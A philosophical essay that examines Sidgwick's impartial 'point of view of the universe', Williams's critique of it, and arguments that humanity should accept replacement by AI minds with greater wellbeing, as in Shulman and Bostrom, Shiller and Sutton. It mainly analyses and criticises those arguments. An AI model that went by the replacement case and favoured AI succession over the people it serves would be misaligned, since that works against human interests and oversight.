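# The objection that the point of view of the universe is alien to human practical reason, and whether that standpoint could recommend humanity's replacement

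## What Sidgwick's point of view of the universe is

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) taught moral philosophy at Cambridge and wrote what is probably the most careful Victorian defence of utilitarianism. "The point of view of the universe" is his phrase for a standpoint from which equal goods count equally, whoever they belong to. Peter Singer drew on this standpoint in the 1970s to argue against favouring our own species, as Hopster recounts in *Science and Speciesism* (2022).

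The standpoint also bears on the proposal that humanity should accept replacement, in which humanity, or its place in the world, would end and other minds such as AI systems would take over. Anyone who recommends this because the successors would be better off is counting good as Sidgwick does, without asking whose it is. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English philosopher and one of the standpoint's best-known critics, thought that nobody lives a human life from that standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) records that he called Sidgwick's phrase "memorably absurd".

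### Sidgwick's sentence

In Book III, chapter XIII of *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick claims that "the good of any one individual is of no more importance" than anybody else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He allows one exception, where there are special grounds to expect more good on one side than on the other. The book came out in 1874, but Sidgwick rewrote this chapter for the 1877 edition to put his own opinions more directly, because his first version had only commented on other moralists.

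The hedge in brackets suggests that he knew this was a figure of speech, since a universe has no point of view. He meant something closer to arithmetic, and he starts with a single life. A person's good on the whole consists of the goods of different times, and a mere difference of date is no reason to care more about one time than another. Someone who skips the dentist this month and suffers for it next year has made a mistake about her own good. He then repeats the step across persons. The goods of all human "or sentient" beings together make up Universal Good, and each individual's good is one part of it among others.

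This claim is only about importance. Sidgwick adds a second claim, about what to do, that "as a rational being I am bound to aim at good generally", and not merely at some part of it. From these two claims he deduces a duty of benevolence, which is to regard anyone else's good as much as one's own, except where the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

One can accept the claim about importance but balk at the claim about action. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), grants that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's from the point of view of the universe, and that we can take up that standpoint in imagination. He then asks whether it should dominate our practical reasoning, given that "we each have our own life to live". *Impartiality* also notes that Sidgwick's "bound" is ambiguous.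 He may have meant only that anyone who declines to aim at the general good is acting immorally, or he may have been making the much bolder claim that such a person is irrational.

Getting from here to utilitarianism takes two more steps. Sidgwick thought that his principle of benevolence supplied the first, which was missing from John Stuart Mill's argument. Mill had reasoned that each person desires their own happiness, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everybody taken together. But even if everyone wants their own happiness, there may be no one who wants the general happiness. The second step is to identify the good with happiness. The principle of benevolence leaves open what is good, as two present-day defenders of Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer, note in their *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*. Sidgwick argues for this step in his next chapter.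 He thinks that, on cool reflection, we can justify the importance we give to knowledge, beauty or freedom only by what they do for the happiness of sentient beings, and he could find no other common measure for weighing such ends against each other. He concludes that the end to aim at is happiness for all sentient beings, "present and to come". A reader can reject this second step and still accept the point of view of the universe, by counting knowledge or friendship among the goods that matter equally whoever has them.

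### The terms

Calling someone *impartial* tells us very little unless we specify towards which group and in what respect. The philosopher Bernard Gert defines a person as impartial in some respect towards some group if what she does in that respect doesn't depend on which members of the group gain or lose by it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from this definition. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates, and impartial among her children when she looks after them, but nobody thinks she ought to look after the candidates too. Sidgwick chooses the widest group there is, every being that can have a good, and asks for impartiality in whatever we aim at.

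Someone can count everyone's good equally and still treat people unequally. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which one can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. He chose the archbishop, whose writing would benefit thousands, and said he would have to choose the same way if the chambermaid were his wife or mother. Godwin gave her good the same weight as Fénelon's, but left her to die because of the benefit to those thousands.

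*Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way a neighbour needs a lift to hospital. Nearly everyone would break the promise, but consequentialists differ from other people about how much it counted in the first place. On the classic version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the promise counts only because of the effects of breaking it, such as the friend's annoyance and some loss of trust, and having made it adds no further reason to keep it.

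*Utilitarianism* is consequentialism that ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing they contain. Sidgwick defines it in terms of the greatest amount of happiness, and happiness is one account of what wellbeing is. If three of four friends choosing a film slightly prefer the thriller but the fourth would be miserable watching it, a utilitarian may well side with the fourth, because utilitarians add up the size of the gains and losses instead of counting votes. The encyclopedia describes the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" as misleading for the same reason.

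The same entry divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent. The point of view of the universe corresponds to perhaps three: that all sentient beings count, that equal benefits count equally whoever receives them, and that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on who ranks them. An objection to hedonism, or to adding up totals, can therefore succeed without affecting the standpoint.

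A reason is *agent-neutral* if it is the same for everyone and *agent-relative* if it refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) illustrates this with a phone call to a friend. Perhaps my reason for ringing her is that the call will make someone happy. In that case it is incidental that she is my friend, and if a stranger would enjoy the call just as much I have just as much reason to ring the stranger. Or perhaps my reason is that it will make *my friend* happy, and then the stranger is no substitute. Nagel's way of drawing the line is to write out the general principle behind the reason, for any person *p* and any act *A*:

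- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

In the agent-relative principle, *p* appears in the condition. Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish, and they can be general, since everybody may have a reason to ring their own friends. But they don't give everybody a common aim. "She is my daughter" is a consideration of this kind, and "they are my species" seems to be one too.

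Last, there is the difference between a *criterion of rightness*, which fixes what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, the way of thinking by which a person should choose. The criterion of a good investment is its total return. It may still be best to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns, because people who chase them tend to do worse. Most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion only, and Sidgwick was explicit that the end which supplies the criterion need not always be "the end at which we consciously aim". If people produce more happiness when they act from motives other than universal philanthropy, then on utilitarian principles they should act from those other motives. (He was even ready to consider that only a few people, and those in private, should use the utilitarian method as a guide.)

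A few lines after his famous sentence about the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick says that each of us ought in practice to be concerned chiefly with a limited number of people, generally in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. Parents can therefore favour their own children, but Sidgwick thinks the justification for doing so has to come from the point of view of the universe. Williams focused his criticism on that requirement.

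### Williams, and four complaints

Bernard Williams spent much of his career arguing that ethical life is too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. He often criticised utilitarianism, most famously in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), whose other half was by the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In a later essay on Sidgwick, he argued that nobody can step completely outside their own life to put a value on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as accepting everyday impartiality, the sort we appeal to when we ask "How would you like it?", but objecting to making it the foundation that must justify everything else in ethics. His alternative, as Paul Russell describes it in *Bernard Williams*, was to think about ethics from a human point of view, which Williams called "not an absurd thing for human beings to do".

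Critics of the standpoint tend to conflate four complaints: that it gives wrong answers, demands too much, alienates people from their lives, and gives them no reason to act. A reply can answer one complaint without answering the others, so the later tests cover them separately.

The most familiar complaint about utilitarianism is that it gives wrong answers. Suppose five hospital patients will die without transplants, and a sixth, in for routine tests, is a match for all of them. If nobody will ever find out, a surgeon who kills him for his organs seems to do the most good available. Most people find this abominable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some utilitarians accept the verdict and distrust the intuition against it, because they think our intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and this is not one. Others rank outcomes so that a killing makes the world worse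 than a death does. Both replies concern the verdict, whereas Williams's argument concerns the reasoning behind it. He supposed that the utilitarian gets the right answer in one of his own best-known examples, and said the issue was also "what sort of considerations come into finding the answer". His argument therefore gives little support to someone who hopes to refute the case for replacing humanity by finding its conclusion repugnant, since that is a complaint about the verdict.

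The objection that the standpoint demands too much is about how much it requires people to sacrifice. A strict consequentialist may not take a pleasure for herself if she could give a stranger a slightly larger one, and may not feed her own children if the food would do more good elsewhere. Some consequentialists reply that any properly impartial morality will demand a great deal, and others that a sensible consequentialist life would look much like an ordinary one. But the objection does not challenge the ranking of outcomes. A person could agree that a world of happier successors would be better and still deny that anyone owes it to those successors to make way.

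Alienation is a different problem from demandingness, and it can arise even when morality requires no sacrifice. A father might take his daughter swimming every Saturday because he has concluded that the world goes best when fathers look after their own children. He gives up nothing, since he would have gone anyway. If something is wrong, it is in how he relates to his daughter and to his own Saturday, and a less demanding morality would not fix it. Consequentialists can reply by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, so he need not think about what is best for the world while at the pool, or perhaps ever. Whether that reply is enough depends on whether he can keep the criterion in the background without it affecting the rest of his life. Williams thought he could not, and this is the least settled part of the dispute.

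Finally, someone might grant that the ranking is correct, not too demanding and harmless to live with, and still ask why she should act on it. Sidgwick says that his argument works against an egoist only if the egoist claims that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because he must then admit that other people's equal happiness is just as good. The argument doesn't apply to an egoist who says merely that he ought to pursue his own happiness. In the book's last chapter, Sidgwick calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and admits that he does not see how to prove that it shouldn't determine a person's ultimate aim. He thought self-interest and benevolence were both rational, and he never found a satisfactory way to reconcile them, as The Philosophers' Magazine notes in its review of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's book *The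 Point of View of the Universe*.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think they can do better by appealing to evolution. They argue that it would have left us believing that we have reason to pursue our own good whether or not we do, so the belief is poor evidence. They see no such explanation for the belief that we should maximise everyone's good, and conclude that reason must have discovered it. Even if this works, it is an argument against egoism, which Williams was not defending. The people he had in mind care about a marriage or a cause, often at some sacrifice to themselves. One could easily give an evolutionary explanation of love for one's children. It is harder to see how to explain the commitment of a man who has given his life to a cause that does nothing for him or his relatives, and who wants to know why he should drop it because something else is better from the point of view of the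 universe.

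## Establishing what the standpoint recommends about replacement

"Humanity should accept replacement" can be read in different ways, and a person should know which is meant before giving up their life's work for it. It might mean that we ought to design our successors and then die out. It might also mean only that the universe would contain more happiness without us, which someone could believe without acting on it. The usual argument supports some readings much better than others.

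### The argument

Counting equal goods equally doesn't by itself get anyone to replacement. The argument needs four premises:

1. Only the total of wellbeing counts, whoever has it.
2. Other minds, such as future AI systems, could have far more wellbeing than human beings per unit of resources.
3. Humanity's survival, or its control over the world, would displace some of that wellbeing.
4. One ought to do whatever is best.

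It seems to follow that one ought to let the other minds take our place, or help them to.

The premise about totals goes further than Sidgwick's point of view of the universe. Someone could count everyone's good equally and still think a world poorer for containing only one kind of mind. The premise also gives weight to the wellbeing of beings who will never exist unless we make them. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", and on a strict version of his view we have no duty to create happy machines. If creating them would harm people now alive, we even have a duty not to. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect most people to reject the strict version, because it also gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. The strict version also helps only before the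 machines are created, because once they exist, their happiness counts too.

Most of Shulman and Bostrom's paper defends the premise about other minds. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at getting wellbeing out of resources, and they describe nine ways digital minds might qualify. A digital mind could cost less to maintain than a human body. It could run thousands of times faster, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year. Designers could also give it a better balance of pleasure and pain than evolution gave us. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters that much. The premise doesn't depend on hedonism either, since digital minds might also have deeper friendships, or preferences that are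 easier to satisfy.

Displacement results from competition for scarce resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal claim to the income, an equal share soon falls below what a human needs to live on. Humans could prevent this by staying in charge and limiting the number of digital minds, but human control would then prevent the wellbeing that the additional minds would have had.

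That one ought to do whatever is best is simply consequentialism. It turns a comparison between two worlds into advice.

### A small budget

Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. Suppose also that a settlement has enough energy to support 1,000 people, and that a year of life, human or digital, contains one unit of wellbeing.

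| Humans | Digital minds | Wellbeing per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 60,000 | 60,500 |
| 1 | 119,880 | 119,881 |
| 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Each person the settlement keeps lowers the total by 119 units a year, so the total is highest with no people. This is because humans take more resources to sustain than digital minds, which are no happier than we are in this example. The result doesn't require anyone to dislike humans or think them inferior.

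A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating two ways of outweighing a human: one extraordinarily efficient being might do it alone, or many ordinary beings might do it together. A single mind with 120 units resembles the "utility monster" from Robert Nozick's objection to utilitarianism, a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone else to it. The settlement's 120 contented newcomers per human are more like immigrants in a housing shortage. Many people would think this difference matters to how we should share things out. But it doesn't change the total, so anyone who accepts the premise about totals has to treat the two cases alike.

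### Extinction and replacement

People who agree that human extinction would be bad can disagree about replacement, because they disagree about what makes extinction bad. On one view, it is bad only because of the fear, pain and early deaths involved, so there would be nothing wrong with the result if everybody freely chose not to have children. Others think that humanity's absence afterwards would be a further loss, and perhaps a far greater one, because of all the happiness, art or science that would never exist. Sidgwick held this kind of view. He had no objection to celibacy, but he wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A minority think the world would be better without us, because human life contains so much suffering or because we do so much damage to other species, though nearly all of them rule out killing anyone to bring this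 about.

Whether humanity has successors matters most to people who agree with Sidgwick. If an asteroid kills everyone, all future happiness is lost, but if AI systems replace us and flourish, happiness continues and may even increase. So the same person can consistently call extinction the greatest of crimes and replacement an improvement. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary on utilitarians in AI companies, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for a threat to intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI, and "hx-risk" for a threat to humans specifically.

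The machines' happiness would be little consolation to someone who valued human art or family life in particular. It would also make little difference to someone who objects only to the manner of extinction. She would think a violent takeover terrible however well the machines lived afterwards. She would think a painless and voluntary replacement permissible, but she need not think that anyone has a duty to arrange it.

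### Five conclusions

"Accepting replacement" covers at least five claims. They get stronger down the table, and each needs something that the one before it did not.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Replacement would be better | The premises about totals, other minds and displacement, and nothing about what anyone ought to do |
| We may let it happen | Also, that allowing the better outcome wrongs nobody |
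| We should not resist | Also, a duty not to obstruct the better outcome, and evidence that resistance would in fact lower the total |
| We should bring it about | The whole premise that one ought to do what is best, and enough confidence in how the successors will turn out |
| We should welcome it | A further premise, that our feelings should follow impersonal value |

Many people will deny that we may do something just because the outcome would be better. Most people deny that the surgeon in the transplant case may kill his patient, though more people would live if he did. If replacing humanity involved killing people, or taking from them what is theirs, they could likewise accept that the outcome would be better but deny that we may bring it about.

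A consequentialist who accepts that we should not resist replacement will find it hard to deny that we should bring it about. If the world would be best with the successors in it, then failing to build them is as wrong as blocking them, unless the attempt would make things worse. People who see a moral difference between doing something and letting it happen can accept the first claim without the second.

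Welcoming replacement doesn't follow from the four premises, because they concern only outcomes and acts. A consequentialist judges feelings by their effects, like everything else, so the last human beings might do everything right and still grieve, provided their grief made nothing worse.

### Who recommends it

The philosopher Derek Shiller came closest to saying that we should bring about humanity's replacement in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He thinks that once we can design creatures whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

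He reaches this conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. He starts from a principle that most people accept, using climate change as his example. The principle is that we shouldn't benefit ourselves in ways that reduce the wellbeing of future generations by far more than we gain, even if the people who suffer would otherwise never have been born. He then argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a matching principle about benefits, that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations where we can do so by giving up comparatively little. Our choices determine who will exist, so we can't make any particular person in the far future worse off than she would have been. A rule against lowering future wellbeing can therefore only be a rule against choosing a lower overall level when a higher one is available, which is hard to distinguish from a rule in favour of choosing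 the higher one. If artificial children would live much better than human ones, the principle favours having artificial children.

Rejecting utilitarianism therefore doesn't refute Shiller's argument. He needs only a strong moral reason to do a great deal of good when it requires little sacrifice, not the premise that only totals count or a duty to do whatever is best. A lot then depends on whether humanity's end would require little sacrifice from the humans. He thinks it could. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation might be much smaller than the one before, with artificial progeny to keep the last people company. That addresses loneliness, but it does less for someone who has worked all her life for a nation or a church that will now end.

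Shiller also leaves open whether replacing ourselves is an obligation or merely "the good and decent thing". He allows that a right to make our own decisions about reproduction may ultimately permit us to keep having human children. He suggests that sceptics could say we owe future generations very little, or that something about us is irreplaceable, though he finds neither convincing. They could also doubt that we could ever know we had created a mind. He calls this "very reasonable", but a precarious basis for strongly rejecting his conclusion, because we may one day understand minds well enough to remove the doubt.

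Shulman and Bostrom say that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world of super-beneficiaries than in one with "life as we know it", which means that replacement would be better by that measure. They also say that once such beings existed, a simple utilitarian would have to hand over all resources to them and "let humanity perish" when we are no longer useful, but they don't recommend replacement themselves.

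Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), thinks, for reasons other than wellbeing, that we should neither resist nor regret succession to AI or to augmented humans. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this succession is inevitable because nobody can run the world according to a single plan, researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He then suggested that we step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". From there he sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of cosmic history, along with the formation of stars.

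Sutton uses Sidgwick's phrase, but he isn't adding up anybody's good. From Sidgwick's standpoint, a new stage of cosmic history has no value unless it makes somebody better off. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't show we should be pleased. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that change should be voluntary. He was less guarded in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), where he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and said we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He comes closest to arguing from the successors' own good in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, where he says that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, but one can agree with that without thinking that anybody has to die out.

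Google co-founder Larry Page's position is less clear. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". This account is second-hand and doesn't establish which of the five conclusions he holds.

It is hard to say how many people in the AI industry think this way. AI Frontiers separates accelerationists, who want more intelligence and energy use in the universe, from utilitarians, and regards the utilitarians as the greater danger because they have more influence and sound kinder. It proposes an alternative called Eigenism, which weights our concern for others by how closely we are connected to them. Its evidence for the danger from utilitarians is mostly a list of people at AI companies with ties to effective altruism, a movement for doing as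 much good as possible, and it concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. It predicts that they would side with the AIs if they had to choose, but it infers this from total utilitarianism, and people often like a theory without accepting all its implications.

AI Frontiers also cites two estimates by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley: about 5% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. Critch's own post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), gives a vaguer and somewhat lower figure. He estimates there that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on his impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is weaker evidence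 than an opinion survey would be. He also lists six attitudes that can lead people to accept replacement, among them misanthropy, romantic attachment to an AI and the idea that AI systems are humanity's children. None of the six is the argument from total wellbeing, so refuting that argument might not change the minds of many of the people he worries about. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the believers few but "positioned in stations of great influence", in a Wall Street Journal passage that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces.

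### Reasons to refuse from the same standpoint

Someone can accept the point of view of the universe and still refuse to be replaced, without appealing to loyalty, if she doubts that the successors would feel anything. The forum essay *Unpicking Extinction* recounts Bostrom's description of a technologically advanced society that builds complex structures but contains nobody who is conscious. If only wellbeing counts, such a society has no value.

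However, ordinary doubt about whether digital minds feel anything isn't enough to offset a ratio of 120 to 1. If there is an even chance that they are happy and an even chance that they feel nothing, the settlement's expected total without humans is still 60,000 units a year, against 1,000 with humans only. The chance that they are happy would have to fall below 1 in 120 for the humans-only total to be higher. Doubt about whether digital lives would be *good* makes a bigger difference. If the minds are as likely to be miserable as happy, and to the same degree, their expected contribution is zero however many there are. Specialists don't agree on whether to expect happiness or misery.

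Nobody can undo extinction, which gives her a reason to wait. If there is an even chance that digital minds feel nothing, as before, and the settlement could find out within a year, waiting that year would lose it 59,000 units of expected wellbeing. But if the minds turn out to feel nothing, the settlement will still have its 1,000 people. At even odds, keeping them adds 500 expected units a year from then on, which makes up for the loss after 118 years. Bostrom similarly says that we should avoid going extinct any time soon, to keep our options open. This only justifies delay, though, and the reason for waiting disappears if the minds turn out to be happy.

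Or she might ask why anyone has to choose. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and a split in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it over 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the total resources so enormous. The second estimate depends heavily on that growth. In a settlement that can support 1,000 people, 0.01% of the resources would support a tenth of a person. The world would need ten thousand times the resources now used to support eight billion people for a 0.01% share to support them at the same level.

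AI Frontiers compares the human share to a terrarium and argues that the split still shows where utilitarian priorities lie. This seems right, at least about the theory. Supporting eight billion people at 119 units each still takes 952 billion units a year, and someone who must always do what is best isn't allowed to use those units that way. So Shulman and Bostrom have to defend the split on other grounds. They say that we might be wrong about morality, that people disagree about it, and that compromise may be the realistic course. Shiller makes a smaller concession, that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity.

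Shulman and Bostrom worry more about how to make the bargain last once digital minds vastly outnumber us. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, though they admit that engineering a person's preferences to secure her consent may be objectionable. On whether this majority should keep paying for us, they point out that we already think it acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

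## Asking whether a human being can act from that standpoint

Anyone who works out the settlement's budget is a human being with friends, promises to keep, and perhaps children. She can see that the total is highest with no people in the settlement. But she would have to act on that result, and Williams doubted that a person like her could act from Sidgwick's standpoint at all. He argued this in an essay on Sidgwick, *The point of view of the universe* (reprinted in 2009), and in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

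### Loyalty as a means

A *disposition* here is a settled tendency to act, feel and judge in a certain way, such as loyalty to one's friends. Sidgwick knew the old charge that utilitarians must stifle affection and spontaneity in favour of calculation, which Godwin had done most to invite by arguing for leaving the chambermaid in the fire. Sidgwick answered that utilitarians should want people to be loyal, truthful and especially fond of their own children wherever this does more good than universal philanthropy. R. M. Hare, who taught Williams at Oxford, similarly thought that we mostly have to rely on simple principles learned in childhood, because we can't work out all the effects of what we do and would be biased in our own favour if we tried.

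Suppose Anna visits an old friend in hospital every week. On Sidgwick's account, her loyalty is good because it leads to visits, and the visits make people happier. Anna instead sees a friend who is ill and would hate to be left alone. Her loyalty consists largely in seeing him this way, so it is part of how the world looks to her. Sidgwick couldn't want her to see her loyalty as a tool, because she would then drop it whenever another tool looked better, and it would stop producing the happiness that justified it.

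The utilitarian needs people who value friendship and truthfulness for their own sake, while he values them for their results. Williams calls this a "deeply uneasy gap" and asks where such a theory could fit in a society or a mind.

### Government House

Sidgwick assigned the theory and the practice to different people. A few enlightened utilitarians would know why loyalty and truthfulness are useful, and everybody else would simply be loyal and truthful. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors.

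Sidgwick thought that enlightened people might live by refined rules, with exceptions that would do harm if everyone tried to use them. It could therefore be right to do in secret, or recommend in private, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. Most people would find this shocking, and he thought it best that they continue to. He added that even the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

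Some utilitarians still defend the secrecy. Williams's complaint about it is partly political, because the arrangement works only while most people misunderstand why they live as they do, and he valued *social transparency*, in which institutions don't depend on such misunderstanding. But his complaint doesn't show that the arrangement is impossible, and Williams thought it likely to do better in practice than in print. He credited Sidgwick with saying who would hold the theory, although he thought Sidgwick was deluded about what those people would be like.

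A bigger difficulty is that the governors also have friends and make promises. If loyalty is effective only in someone who doesn't see it as a tool, that must be true of governors too. Each governor therefore has to combine the theory and the practice in one mind, which dividing society into two classes was supposed to avoid.

The case for replacement could lead to a version of Government House utilitarianism. A few people who controlled the technology might conclude that total wellbeing would be highest without humanity, and think it best for everyone else to go on planning for their grandchildren, unaware of this conclusion. Utilitarian premises allow this secrecy if it produces the most wellbeing. Someone who found out would have a complaint even if the calculation were correct, because other people had decided her descendants' future for reasons they hid from her.

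### The cool hour

Hare made the theorist and the agent the same person at different times. In a "cool hour", a phrase from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, this person examines her principles as a utilitarian. She then acts on them in everyday life without calculating.

Williams objects that she can't keep the two apart. If Anna decides on Sunday evening that her loyalty is justified by its results, she will still know this on Wednesday, when her friend is bad-tempered and she could do more good by spending the afternoon helping strangers. Her loyalty was supposed to keep her with her friend on afternoons like that. But in a passage from *Truth and Truthfulness*, quoted in Smyth's *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Williams writes that someone in her position "has no thought to fall back on" except that the disposition is useful. That afternoon it isn't useful, so to keep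 it she would have to forget why she has it. Williams thinks this deliberate forgetting plays the same role within one person that class barriers played for Sidgwick.

This seems too quick, because people often know what a feeling is good for without losing it. A mother can read that parental love evolved because it helped genes to spread, and still love her son as much as before. Smyth points out that ordinary moral thinking already mixes the two kinds of justification. People naturally ask of a habit, "What if everyone acted this way?", and the answer justifies the habit by something outside it. On Smyth's reading, the damage comes when the two justifications support different actions. In an example Smyth takes from the philosopher Edward Craig, frightened people enthrone a king to protect them from violent death. A rebellion breaks out, and the king orders them to fight, which exposes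 them to the death they feared. If they are loyal only for the sake of protection, they will go home, and there will be no king to protect anybody.

Nobody in Craig's story has to be a utilitarian, because reflecting on a loyalty can endanger it whatever one's moral theory. A follower of Sidgwick would differ mainly in facing that danger more often, since there is nearly always a stranger who would benefit more from the afternoon.

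Williams has another objection, which doesn't depend on whether Anna's loyalty lasts until Wednesday. He denies that she reached the point of view of the universe on Sunday. Her thinking at the table was part of her life, and she was still the same Anna whose loyalty was in question. In his essay on Sidgwick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that "there is simply no conceivable exercise" of stepping completely outside oneself to evaluate everything one cares about. Anna's commitments give her some reason to go on living and much of her sense of what matters, so if she could leave them all behind, she would have very little to judge them with.

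A defender of Sidgwick can reply that Anna only has to see that her friend's good is no more important than a stranger's, much as she might see that a proof is valid, and that she can do this without leaving anything behind. This is roughly de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), their reply to critics, they again defend the idea that reason can take us as far as impartial benevolence.

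Williams could grant them that claim and still resist their conclusion. He says that utilitarianism rests on both Sidgwick's principle and a second intuition, that there are no other basic ethical considerations. Anna might agree that her friend's good has no special importance in itself, and still think that being his friend gives her a reason of its own to visit him. Utilitarians sometimes reply that one principle is simpler than several. Williams answers that having few assumptions is no advantage unless they are enough for the job. Empiricists made the seemingly economical assumption that the mind starts out empty, and then needed elaborate and implausible explanations of how people learn anything. So people may be able to reason their way to Sidgwick's standpoint without this showing that anyone should act from it alone, as a strict utilitarian case for replacement requires.

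### A test that nobody set

People who have no wish to live from the point of view of the universe may still feel that, seen from there, human beings hardly matter. Williams discusses this feeling in a late essay, *The Human Prejudice*. He finds it in Bertrand Russell, who wrote about the tininess of the earth and the vast, pitiless expanses around it. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

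Williams thinks the feeling comes from confusing the absence of any test of cosmic importance with failing one. In the Renaissance almost everyone thought that human beings had a definite place in the scheme of things. Some thought it was a high one because we were the most perfect of creatures, and others thought that we were wretched sinners but that God was watching us closely. Someone who now says that our importance is vanishingly small still assumes that we have a place in such a scheme, but puts us at the bottom. If we give up that assumption, human activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view, unless we one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect.

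This counts against Sutton more than against Sidgwick. Sutton ranks the arrival of designed minds alongside the formation of stars, and if Williams is right there is no such ranking. Sidgwick never assumed one, and says only that nobody's good is more important than anybody else's. But the lack of a ranking wouldn't make everyone's good equally important. Sidgwick needs everyone's good to have some importance, and the same amount, whoever is judging, and Williams thinks that nothing has importance of that kind.

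A utilitarian who does without the point of view of the universe can still say that pain matters from the sufferer's own point of view, but has to explain why it should matter equally to everyone else. Williams adds, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, that if we described the world from no point of view, we would have to use roughly the concepts of physics. Nobody knows how many of our psychological concepts would remain in that description, so Sidgwick's concept of happiness might not.

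Williams's view also rules out one argument against replacing humanity. He approves of Nietzsche's fable about clever creatures who invented knowledge on a planet orbiting a star. The creatures died, the star went out, and it was as though nothing had happened. If that is right, the cosmos would be no poorer without us, so anyone who opposes replacement has to say that it matters to them, or to us.

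### The observer who feels every pain

Many utilitarians explain impartiality by imagining an *ideal observer*, who knows everything and favours nobody. Roderick Firth, who proposed one version in 1952, called him "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". In the version Williams examines, the observer takes on all suffering equally. We care more about suffering close to us, in our own family, country or species, and we are supposed to correct for this by following the observer.

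Williams first doubts that knowing what the observer would prefer tells us what to do. Animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, so perhaps we ought to police nature. Utilitarians usually reply that we have better uses for our time. Williams suspects this is a rationalisation, and that people really reject the idea because it seems crazy. A determined utilitarian could say that it seems crazy only because nobody knows how to do it yet.

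Williams then takes the model literally. He imagines feeling, even for a few seconds, every pain that any creature is now undergoing, as vividly as one's own. He calls this "an unendurable nightmare", and says that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet, and any other planets that contained as much suffering. He concludes that we shouldn't call our inability to care equally about all suffering a prejudice, because we couldn't exist or stay sane if we cared that way.

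This argument has a serious flaw as an objection to Sidgwick, because the observer feels no happiness. Williams leaves happiness out to keep the model simple, but Sidgwick counts it. Suppose a planet contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering each year. An observer who feels only the suffering prefers an empty planet, since zero is better than minus 60. An observer who feels both has a balance of plus 40 and leaves the planet alone. He would want to destroy it only if it contained more suffering than happiness, and Williams gives no argument that it does. Williams's objection works against *negative utilitarianism*, the view that we should only reduce suffering, but not against Sidgwick's kind.

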